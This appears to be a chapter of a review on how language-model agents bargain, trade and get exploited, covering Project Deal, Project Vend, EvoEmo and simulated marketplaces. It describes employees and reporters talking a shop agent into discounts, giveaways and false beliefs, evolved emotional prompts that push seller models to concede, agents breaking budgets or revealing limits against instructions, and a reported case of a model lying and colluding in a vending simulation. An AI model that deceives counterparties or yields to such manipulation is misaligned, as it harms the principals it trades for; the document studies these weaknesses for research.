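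Testing for a disposition effect in live trading requires comparing agents that hold the same asset at the same moment and make the same forecast, but bought at different prices. The memecoin accounts all used one model in one small market, so their records might allow this comparison, although the users' instructions differed. Barton and colleagues do not report one. Public contests such as Alpha Arena, in which six models each trade $10,000 of real money, publish profits and losses, which are not enough for this test.

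### Who takes the other side

In Ouyang and Sui's market, every counterparty is another language model, and selling a winner can benefit the seller. A share is worth 14, so if an agent sells one of its original shares at 17, the buyer overpays by 3. At 14, neither side gains on average, because cash and shares earn the same return. The seller loses only if it sells below 14. For example, an agent that bought at 10 and sells at 12 loses 2 to the buyer. Ouyang and Sui do not report how much sellers gained or lost in total from such trades.

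The memecoin accounts traded against pools of tokens that other investors supplied. Of the 2.3% fee, 0.3 points went to these investors and 2 points to the protocol that ran the market. On roughly 20 million dollars of trading, the fees would come to about 460,000 dollars. They were charged for trading itself, so they do not count as exploitation.

Neither Zhang nor Barton and colleagues measured a counterparty's profit. Someone who knew that many agents would sell after a 10% rise could wait to buy from them, but would profit only if the agents' selling pushed the price below what the asset was worth. Measuring that profit would require estimating how many sales happened because of the purchase price, then calculating what the buyers later earned on those shares.

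## Who gains when agents bargain with people and with other agents

An agent can pay too much for several reasons. Suppose an item cost the seller $40, is worth $60 to the buyer's principal, and sells for $57. The buyer's agent may have bargained weakly, for example by revealing its limit or conceding faster than the seller. It may have agreed too readily, accepting $57 when one more counteroffer would have lowered the price to $53. Or it may have been inconsistent, and would have held out for $50 if the seller had worded the same offer differently.

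The principal loses money in each case, but the remedies differ. An agent that settles at 57 regardless of the wording has no framing effect to remove. The seller's gain from such an agent is not exploitation, because it does not come from inconsistency.

### A market in employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which agents traded real goods for real money. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each 100 dollars to spend. Claude interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

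Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, so the employees exchanged the goods after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real only after a survey.

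The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
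| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Each price effect was more than a tenth of the average price, which was 20.05 dollars. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate how much better they haggled. Opus sellers got an average of 24.18 dollars from Haiku buyers and 18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, so much of it probably comes from differences in the items.

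In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for 38 dollars when Haiku was the seller's agent and 65 dollars when Opus was. In the 65-dollar sale, the buyer's agent, also Opus, had advertised that it could spend up to 100 dollars. The seller's agent asked for 75, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they split the difference. In another case, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at 60 dollars and competing buyers bid it up to 65, while Haiku listed it at 40 and came down to 35. Haiku gave up 20 dollars of the 30-dollar difference in its listing, before any buyer spoke, which looks more like weak selling than a reaction to someone else's wording.

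The participants didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The ratings aren't wrong, because a deal can be fair and still be 2 dollars worse than the one another agent would have got.

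Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the instructions had no significant effect. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay significantly less either. Anthropic did not assign these instructions at random, so the comparison is weaker than the one between models.

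The random assignment of models is good evidence that Haiku caused the worse results, but it doesn't explain how. Anthropic did not vary the wording of otherwise identical offers, so the experiment cannot show whether Haiku was inconsistent.

### When the instructions matter more than the model

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion about instructions. They asked people to write a negotiating playbook for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving $4,000 to divide. Participants could simulate negotiations and revise their playbooks as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents got more of that $4,000.

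The personal characteristics of the participants who wrote the agents' instructions explained about 17% of the variation in results, although the agents had no access to them. Embeddings of the instructions, which represent the text as lists of numbers, explained 63%. Using better models made little difference. Other participants bargained with each other over the same car, and their results varied about as much as the agents' or somewhat less. Nobody in the study bargained against an agent.

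The two findings about instructions may be compatible. Anthropic looked only at whether an employee had asked for aggressive bargaining, but a playbook can set the opening price, the size of each concession and when to walk away. In the car experiment, an agent could lose because its principal had written a poor strategy, even if it followed that strategy consistently.

### Broken budgets and early settlements

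Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides received the list price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had instructions to get the lowest price it could and one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the list price.

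A weaker agent usually got worse terms. Zhu and colleagues compared pairings of models on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. The average payment rose by 1 to 2% when GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen2.5 model replaced the buyer, and fell by 7 to 14% when one of them replaced the seller. A lower price reduces the seller's profit by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue. If an item that cost the seller $80 sells for $86 instead of $100, revenue falls by 14% but profit falls by 70%, from $20 to $6.

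The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the other pairings, whereas the two mattered almost equally in Project Deal. The difference may be because only Zhu's sellers knew how far the price could fall, so a weak seller had more to give away.

The agents also broke their limits, with buyers exceeding their budgets and sellers going below their costs. The table gives the share of cases for each.

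| Model | Buyer over budget | Seller below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No buyer exceeded its budget when the budget was at or above the list price. When the budget was below the wholesale cost, any deal broke at least one side's limit, so both agents should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B broke its limits most often, but as a buyer it was also especially likely to keep haggling until the 30-round cap. A failure to recognise that no acceptable deal exists would explain both behaviours, while being too ready to agree would explain only the broken limits.

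Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues call this early settlement and argue that agents stop trying once the price is within budget. But part of the gap arises because a budget below the list price forces a discount. If an item lists at 100 dollars and the budget is 85, every deal within budget has a discount of at least 15%. It would be fairer to compare a budget equal to the list price with one 20% above it, since neither forces a discount. An agent told to get the lowest price should bargain identically in both cases, so a difference would be evidence of inconsistency.

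Some buyers with the largest budget paid more than the list price, even though they had been given that price. This often happened after the buyer revealed its budget and the seller raised its price toward that figure. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen2.5 models made this mistake, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not.

### A benchmark for lost value

A price alone doesn't show whether an agent wasted value or let the other side have it. Liang and Xu, whose study of supply contracts appeared in the section on opening offers, measured the two separately. They calculated the game's equilibrium, in which perfectly rational parties choose their best strategies and learn what they can from each other's offers, and compared it with 9,840 negotiations between models.

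Profits in the game shrank with every round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a contract signed in the third round is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the same contract signed in the first. Rational parties would need 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. The models captured about 95% of the best attainable surplus before discounting for delay and 61 to 75% after, depending on the discount factors, so they lost 21 to 34% of that surplus to delay.

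| Models | Rounds | Surplus before delay | Surplus after delay | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The strongest models found better contracts but took longer, and after discounting for delay they ended up no better off than the weakest. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test. A firm's real loss from delay could be much smaller, because a round between two models takes seconds. Within the game, though, the models were too slow to agree and would have earned more by settling sooner.

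The contracts that lost one side money are a different failure, and the prompts told every agent to reject them. Suppose a buyer expects to sell about 40 units at 60 dollars each. Ordering 80 units won't raise its revenue above about 2,400 dollars, so it loses about 200 dollars if it pays 2,600 for them. The seller, whose cost is 30 dollars a unit, makes 200. A buyer that accepts this contract may have been eager to agree, or it may have multiplied 80 by 60 and expected a large profit. Stronger models agreed to almost no such contracts, perhaps because they calculate better, but they may also be less eager to agree.

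When a model played against itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Because the same model played both roles, the Qwen figure could mean that Qwen buys well or that it sells badly. Matches between different companies' models suggest that it sells badly, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller against the other two companies' flagships. Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

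The discount factors stated in the prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. A party that can wait longer should get a better deal, so responding to these numbers is not in itself a bias. But a firm can give its agent a discount factor that doesn't match the firm's actual patience, which is another way instructions can matter more than Project Deal suggests.

### People and models in separate groups

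Some experiments have people and models play the same game separately. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private, random value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. A player who valued blue at 20 cents could therefore profit by trading blue chips for green ones with a player who valued blue at 90 cents.

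Separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and custom statistical agents then played from the same starting positions. In the three-colour version of the game, Qian and colleagues found that the best language-model groups captured 62% of the maximum surplus and the human groups 59%. Across the versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro groups captured 42 to 45% and the statistical agents 74 to 80%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals through different behaviour. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more, sometimes five for one, and they proposed trades that would have lost them money more often than people did. Other copies of the same model readily accepted. A group's total doesn't show how much an agent lost by being generous, because another agent received what it gave away. If GPT-4o had played against the statistical agents,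 which usually asked for more chips than they offered, the same generosity could have made it lose.

Qian and colleagues also checked whether players had missed better trades. In one game, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 swapped nine red for nine blue, a gain of 1.80 dollars. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, a gain of 2 dollars, but the first player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o agents often committed their chips too early in this way. This suggests they may be too ready to agree, though the measure relies on hindsight, because a player can't know that a better offer will come next.

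*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared existing records of people negotiating the price of a house with negotiations in which each of four small OpenAI models played both sides. The seller would accept no less than 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay no more than 235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, 230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at 225,000, so the seller's principal gained nothing. Several models revealed the seller's minimum early, against their instructions.

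Shah and colleagues then strengthened or weakened the position of one side or both by changing their alternatives and deadlines. In the version with details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at 235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was strong, and GPT-4o-mini at 225,000. The models failed to respond to bargaining strength, which should matter. This isn't a framing effect, because an agent can ignore bargaining strength without contradicting itself.

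o4-mini shows the clearest hint of instability. With a strong buyer, it typically settled at 235,000 when the prompt included the property details and 225,000 when it did not. The whole surplus went to the seller in the first case and to the buyer in the second, although the limits, alternatives and deadlines were the same. This isn't a pure test of framing, because the details included recent sales nearby, which a seller could reasonably use as an argument. But it is hard to see why the details should make a buyer in a strong position pay its maximum.

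### People bargaining directly with a model

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained over how to divide 100 points, either with another person or with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. The first player made an offer, which the second player could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer, and if that was refused, both players got nothing. Each earlier refusal cut the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

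The game has a simple solution if both players care only about points. In the last stage, the first player could keep almost all 100 points, which by then would be worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. To match that in the middle stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. The second player would keep the other 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. So the first player needs to offer only 16 points at the start.

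Hardly anyone offered as little as 16 points. People offered 41.7 points on average to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. When they moved first, they earned 51.4 points against people and 56.3 against GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in nearly every game in which it moved first. A much lower offer might have earned it less, because people rejected about one in seven of its offers below 50.

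GPT-5.4 rejected 20 of the 130 opening offers in the main human-against-model condition, so it was not simply too ready to agree. After each rejection, it proposed a split that was worth less to it than the offer it had refused. Its counteroffers gave the person 58 points on average and kept 42, which were worth only 16.8 after the discount for delay (42 × 0.4). An agent that refuses 30 points and then proposes this split is asking for less than it was offered. This could be inconsistency, if the model overlooked the discount when it compared 30 with 42. It could also be a preference for fairness, because the rejection reduces the person's share even more. Whenever people rejected GPT-5.4's opening offers, they also proposed splits that were worth less to them than what they had refused.

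In that condition, nobody received GPT-5.4's points, whereas an agent's principal would receive its earnings. Fu and colleagues therefore added a version in which each participant had a 50% chance of being paid according to what an AI agent earned against someone else. Participants did not make significantly better offers to GPT-5.4, but they accepted 97.6% of its unequal offers, up from 86.0%. So an agent may get better terms when people know that a person will receive the money.

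Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people, but the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

An AI agent can also benefit the people it bargains with. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied group negotiations in which people could let an AI delegate bargain for them. The delegates bargained better than people did, but only about half of the benefit went to their users. The rest went to other group members, apparently because the delegates proposed better trades. Even so, people did not reliably choose to use them.

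### Separating the causes

An experimenter could use a scripted seller to separate a buyer's readiness to agree from its inconsistency. Suppose the seller asks for $58, $55, $52 and then $50, whatever the buyer says, and the experimenter repeats the negotiation many times under each of two equivalent wordings. The item is worth $60 to the buyer, who loses nothing by waiting.

| Price under first wording | Price under second wording | Likely cause |
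|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | No problem |
| 58 | 58 | Too ready to agree |
| 50 | 58 | Inconsistent |

The repeats are necessary because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and only a difference larger than that variation counts as an effect of wording. The seller must also be certain to stay. If there is a 70% chance that the seller leaves after a refusal, waiting for 55 gains the buyer 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 dollars on average, which is less than the 2 dollars gained by accepting 58.

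This fixed script can't detect weak counteroffers, because the seller ignores them. Detecting them requires a program that concedes less when the buyer concedes quickly, like the rule-based counterparty in TERMS-Bench. If a buyer waits patiently against the fixed script but pays too much against the responsive program regardless of the wording, it is bargaining weakly.

Experiments with real goods could borrow part of this design. Anthropic had two all-Opus markets with the same people and belongings, so it could have estimated how much wording alone moves a price by rewording half the listings in one of them, without changing any facts or asking prices.

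## Whether counterparties exploit the inconsistencies

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the wording, the opening price or the list order, and no counterparty was looking for a way to profit. These experiments therefore don't establish that anyone profits from the biases they measured.

### What exploitation requires

To exploit an inconsistency, a counterparty must be able to trigger it. A seller can rewrite a description or open at a higher price, but usually only the marketplace can move a product up the list. The gain must also exceed the cost of finding the inconsistency, and the agent must buy from the seller instead of going elsewhere.

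Suppose a shop makes 30 dollars on each pair of headphones, and 300 of every 1,000 shopping agents that visit buy a pair, for a profit of 9,000 dollars. The shop adds a sentence that makes the headphones look better and raises the price by 10 dollars. If 280 agents still buy, the profit rises to 280 × 40 = 11,200 dollars. If only 200 do, it falls to 8,000 dollars. The change increases profit only if more than 225 agents buy, before counting the cost of testing sentences.

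Testing what sways an agent can be cheap for a seller. ABxLab, a tool from the MIT Media Lab, intercepts a web page before an agent sees it, changes a price or rating or adds a nudge, and records what the agent does. Researchers have used it to run more than 80,000 experiments on 17 agents, and a seller could run similar tests on its own pages. A sentence that works on one copy of a model should also work on the other copies, so the seller can spread the cost of finding it over many sales.

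Sellers may also be able to exploit different models in similar ways. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) covers tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which a product chosen by one agent was also chosen by at least one other 73% of the time. But agents can choose the same product because it is good, not because they share a bias. The preferences for list positions described earlier differed between models, and an update reversed one of them, so a seller might have to keep testing.

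### A simulated platform and its sellers

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a marketplace with six sellers, a platform that ranks their products and a shopping agent that picks one. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error. The shopping agent was a fixed formula rather than a language model. Affonso calibrated the formula to earlier measurements of language models' biases, and it could not learn from a bad purchase.

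The formula gives each product a score of

*U* = 0.15*q* − 0.30*p* + *B*,

where *q* is the product's quality, *p* is its price, and *B* is the sum of the bias terms that apply to it.

| Bias term | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One of the first three places in the list | +0.90 |
| First place | a further +0.40 |
| Last place | +0.15 |
| A badge such as "Top Pick" | +1.20 |
| A "Sponsored" label | −0.35 |
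| Manipulative description, at each of three levels | +0.50, reduced in less visible places |
| A decoy that makes the product look better | +0.40 |

The agent then picks a product at random, with probabilities calculated from these scores the same way as the token probabilities described earlier, at temperature 1.

In each round, the platform chose how much weight its ranking gave to sellers' bids for prominence, from 0 (quality alone) to 1 (bids alone). It also chose a rule for awarding badges and whether to show a decoy. Each seller chose how much to bid and how far to manipulate its description with keywords, anchoring language or framing. All of them used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and mostly repeats the action with the highest estimate. They did not communicate, and they did not need to know the agent's biases.

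Affonso ran each version 100 times for 20,000 rounds and measured consumer surplus over the last 40% of rounds. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The joint loss was more than twice the 17.4% (27.0 − 9.6) expected from adding the separate effects. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because a platform and its sellers exploit the same agent without any agreement between them.

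Affonso attributes the benefit from sellers' learning to better products earning higher margins, which pay for better descriptions. But the sellers' profit formula includes no cost for rewriting a description. The benefit more likely arises because manipulation works best near the top of the list, where a ranking by quality puts the best products.

The sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 7 to 9% when the ranking's weight on bids was fixed at 0 to 0.67, but cut it by 69% when the weight was 1 and the ranking ignored quality. Affonso describes the ranking as a switch that turns harm on or off, but tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the change could be more gradual.

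Position was the most important bias. Consumers lost 29.4% with only the position terms active, but gained 10.3% with only the manipulation term active. When Affonso removed all the bias terms, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

### How far the formula resembles a model

The formula's scores depend very little on the products' quality and price. Quality ranged from 0.20 to 0.90 and price from 0.32 to 0.49, but together these differences put the best product's score only about 0.05 above the worst's. Without the bias terms, the formula would pick the best product 17% of the time and the worst 16%, and consumer surplus would be about 0.14.

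The baseline of 0.303 is much higher because the platform puts the best product first and gives it the badge, which leads the agent to pick it about 61% of the time. The biases therefore help consumers when the platform is honest. Even after both sides learned to exploit the agent, consumers did better than they would have with an unbiased version of the same formula. They mainly lost the benefit of an honest ranking.

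The formula is also much less sensitive to price than the models it simulates. A place among the first three adds 0.90, which offsets a price increase of 0.90/0.30 = 3 units, although the most expensive product costs only 0.49. In the mock-shop experiment that Affonso used for calibration, a place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell to 10.6 points.

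The simulation's formula also makes the agent always buy one of the six products. The two worst cost more than their quality was worth, and a sensible agent would refuse both. In a version where consumers overrode half of the agent's choices, the loss fell from 37.1% to 15.1%. On the other hand, sellers in the simulation could not raise their prices, and a real seller might profit most from a prominent position by doing so.

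The simulation supports the narrow claim that counterparties can find a bias through ordinary profit-seeking, without looking for it. The size of the loss depends on the formula.

### Emotions evolved against model sellers

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used live models on both sides of a price negotiation. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, making nine pairings. They bargained over 20 items from the Craigslist dataset used in the anchoring experiment described earlier. The sellers had ordinary instructions, while the buyers followed emotional policies that evolved over repeated negotiations.

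A policy is a table of probabilities for moving from one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutral, to another. Before each message, the program draws the next emotion and adds a line to the buyer's prompt saying that it feels that way. After a deal, the policy's reward is

savings / (1 + log(rounds)),

multiplied by a constant, and without a deal it is zero. The program keeps the policies with the highest rewards, combines parts of them, changes some emotions at random and tests the new generation.

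The evolved buyers saved more in all nine pairings than both the baseline with no emotional instructions and the baseline that kept a single emotion throughout. The table shows how results changed as the policies evolved. Savings are the percentage reduction from the seller's opening price.

| Generations | Savings | Negotiations ending in a deal | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
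| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

Buyers often gained even from expressing one emotion throughout. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to angry or disgusted buyers, and DeepSeek sellers to sad or fearful ones. Gemini sellers resisted constant emotions but still did worse against evolved policies. Negative emotions also made negotiations more likely to end without a deal.

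The search need not cost much. Testing 20 policies twice in each of five generations takes 200 negotiations. At an assumed 5 cents per negotiation, the search would cost 10 dollars, which a buyer could recover by getting another 2% off the price of one 500-dollar sofa.

It is less clear whether this exploits an inconsistency. If a seller accepts 300 dollars from an angry buyer but refuses the same offer from a calm one, its price depends on the wording. But anger can also be evidence that the buyer is about to leave, which gives the seller a reason to concede. Instructing the buyer to feel angry may also lower its offers. Long and colleagues let the buyer choose its offers, so the experiment doesn't separate these causes. A cleaner test would fix the buyer's offers and change only the emotional language.

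Long and colleagues tested each policy against the seller model it had evolved against. That is a fair test of a buyer who knows which model it faces, but a policy that works on GPT-5-mini might fail on DeepSeek.

They also report that sellers learned manipulative tactics through the optimisation, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, or making false claims about demand. But only the buyers' emotions evolved, so the sellers' tactics look more like ordinary model behaviour than the result of a search for weaknesses.

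### Fake discounts

The effect of a claimed discount is one of the easiest for a shop to trigger, because the shop can put any "was" price next to the real one. If an agent buys a sweater at "60 dollars, was 199" but would not buy it at 60 dollars with no earlier price shown, the "was" price has acted as an anchor.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a November 2026 test in which nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models fell for a plainly false discount in 37% of the runs. Claude Opus was the only one that never did. If the runs were split evenly, at 684 per model, the other eight models bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average.

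These are recent models, and the zero for Claude Opus suggests that not all of them share the weakness. We can't tell how much of the 37% is anchoring without knowing how often the same models buy the same item at the same price when no discount is claimed, since an agent that would have bought it anyway loses nothing to the fake discount. An agent can also be misled without being inconsistent if it believes the item recently sold for more and takes this as a sign of quality.

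Shops already use false discounts on people. Hawkins (2026), in *This New Study Shows That 15% Of Black Friday Deals Were Actually Fake*, reports PriceLasso research on Black Friday and Cyber Monday that found GameStop and Shein were the worst offenders. Any agent that reads a shop's page also sees the false discounts posted for human customers, at no extra cost to the shop.

The security company F-Secure describes a case in which a user asked ChatGPT about a sweater advertised on a news site by a real scam shop. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its claims that the sweater was marked down from $199 to $59.99 and that only six were left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) similarly reports that AI tools were directing shoppers to scammers' sites. A buyer with consistent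 valuations can also fall for a shop that never delivers, so these cases are better evidence that agents repeat sellers' claims than that scammers profit from inconsistent valuations.

### An office shop that gave discounts

The best-documented case with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It was instructed to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (instructions quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*).

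Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. They talked it into issuing many discount codes, and other customers then cited those discounts to get their own quoted prices reduced. The agent also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When employees became keen on metal cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss.

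The shop lost money overall. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to a large purchase of metal cubes that the agent then sold at a loss, but does not say how much the discounts cost. The agent also missed some profit for reasons unrelated to persuasion. When one customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, the agent only said that it would keep the request in mind.

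An employee asked why the shop offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed the point was good and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, Anthropic changed the model, first to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and also changed the shop:

- The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item.
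- The agent could use a web browser to compare suppliers, and its instructions told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.
- Payment links let it collect the money before it ordered an item.
- A second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. The checks raised prices and lengthened delivery estimates, but made both more realistic. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts, but employees had begun to tire of asking for them, so the changes to the agent don't explain all of the improvement.

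The chief executive was less useful. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop issued three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started making money in spite of the chief executive.

Employees also found new weaknesses. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the two agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the customer 60 dollars if the price rose to 80 cents and receive 60 dollars if it fell to 50. This could have been a fair bet, but US law has banned onion futures since 1958, and the agents cancelled the plan when another employee told them about the ban. Separately, an employee convinced Claudius,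 without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the setups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. Because they tested both setups, these losses don't show how well the changes worked.

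### Eagerness to please or inconsistency

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, so they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. That would explain the discounts even if the agent valued its stock consistently, because an agent that gives a discount to everybody who asks, however they ask, is too ready to agree. When an agent sells a cube below cost because it never looked up the cost, the problem is missing information, and the right remedy is to show it the purchase price.

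Other parts of the record look more like inconsistency. The agent charged customers different prices for the same goods, depending on what they said to it. It also accepted the argument against discount codes and then acted against its own conclusion. It may have lost track of the decision, since Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems in the first phase.

A 10-dollar refund costs the shop as much as a 10-dollar discount, so an agent that gives fewer discounts but more refunds may be responding to the name. Some customers may have had good reasons to ask for refunds, so testing this would require comparing requests that differed only in wording. Anthropic did not run this comparison, and customers at the shop asked for whatever they liked.

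Newer models may not be as eager to please when they run a business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine for a year and are scored on their final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Opus 5 lied and colluded in this simulation. A high balance doesn't show that a model would refuse a persuasive colleague on Slack, but a model that deceives others for profit is unlikely to be too nice to do business.

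### Money pumps and offers aimed at agents

None of these accounts records a completed money pump against an agent in real use. The closest case is from the second phase of Project Vend, when employees tried to profit by buying gold bars below market value. Even if they had succeeded, this would not have been a money pump in the strict sense, because the shop would have ended up without the gold and the profit would have come from reselling it elsewhere.

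A shop agent that grants both discounts and refunds could be open to a real money pump. Suppose a customer uses a 25% code to buy a 20-dollar cube for 15 dollars, returns it, and persuades the agent to refund the list price. The shop has its cube back but has lost 5 dollars, and the customer can repeat the process. Anthropic does not report that anybody tried this. A buying agent is harder to pump because most shops don't offer to buy goods back at a negotiated price.

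There is also little evidence that merchants adjust their offers to agents. The manipulative descriptions in Magentic Marketplace came from the researchers who built it. Anthropic did not test whether any agent in Project Deal had found and used another agent's bias.

Tangermann (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices*, reports that the same products cost 21.6% more on average in Google's AI Mode, a conversational search service, than in Google's ordinary search. The figure comes from Productrise, a firm that tracked more than two million listings in the United States and Britain in August 2026. It could be read as evidence that merchants or platforms charge AI users more.

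The AI Downside's *Google's AI Mode Shows You Pricier Products Than Search Does* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. Productrise sells tools that help merchants rank in Google Shopping. Only 1.28% of the products in ordinary search also appeared in AI Mode, and prices differed for only 38.1% of those matches. If the 21.6% is an average over all the matches, the prices that differed must have been about 57% higher on average. A gap that large could easily come from AI Mode showing a different seller. Google says that both services draw on the same product data. A higher displayed price also doesn't show whether an agent's inconsistency helped anybody charge it.

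Firms have an interest in learning what agents respond to. Andreessen Horowitz published its findings on shopping agents in a newsletter with "How to Win Bots" in its title. A merchant could also adapt to agents unintentionally. If many of its visitors are agents, and it tests two descriptions and keeps the one that sells more, it will gradually select for whatever sways agents, as the sellers did in Affonso's simulation.

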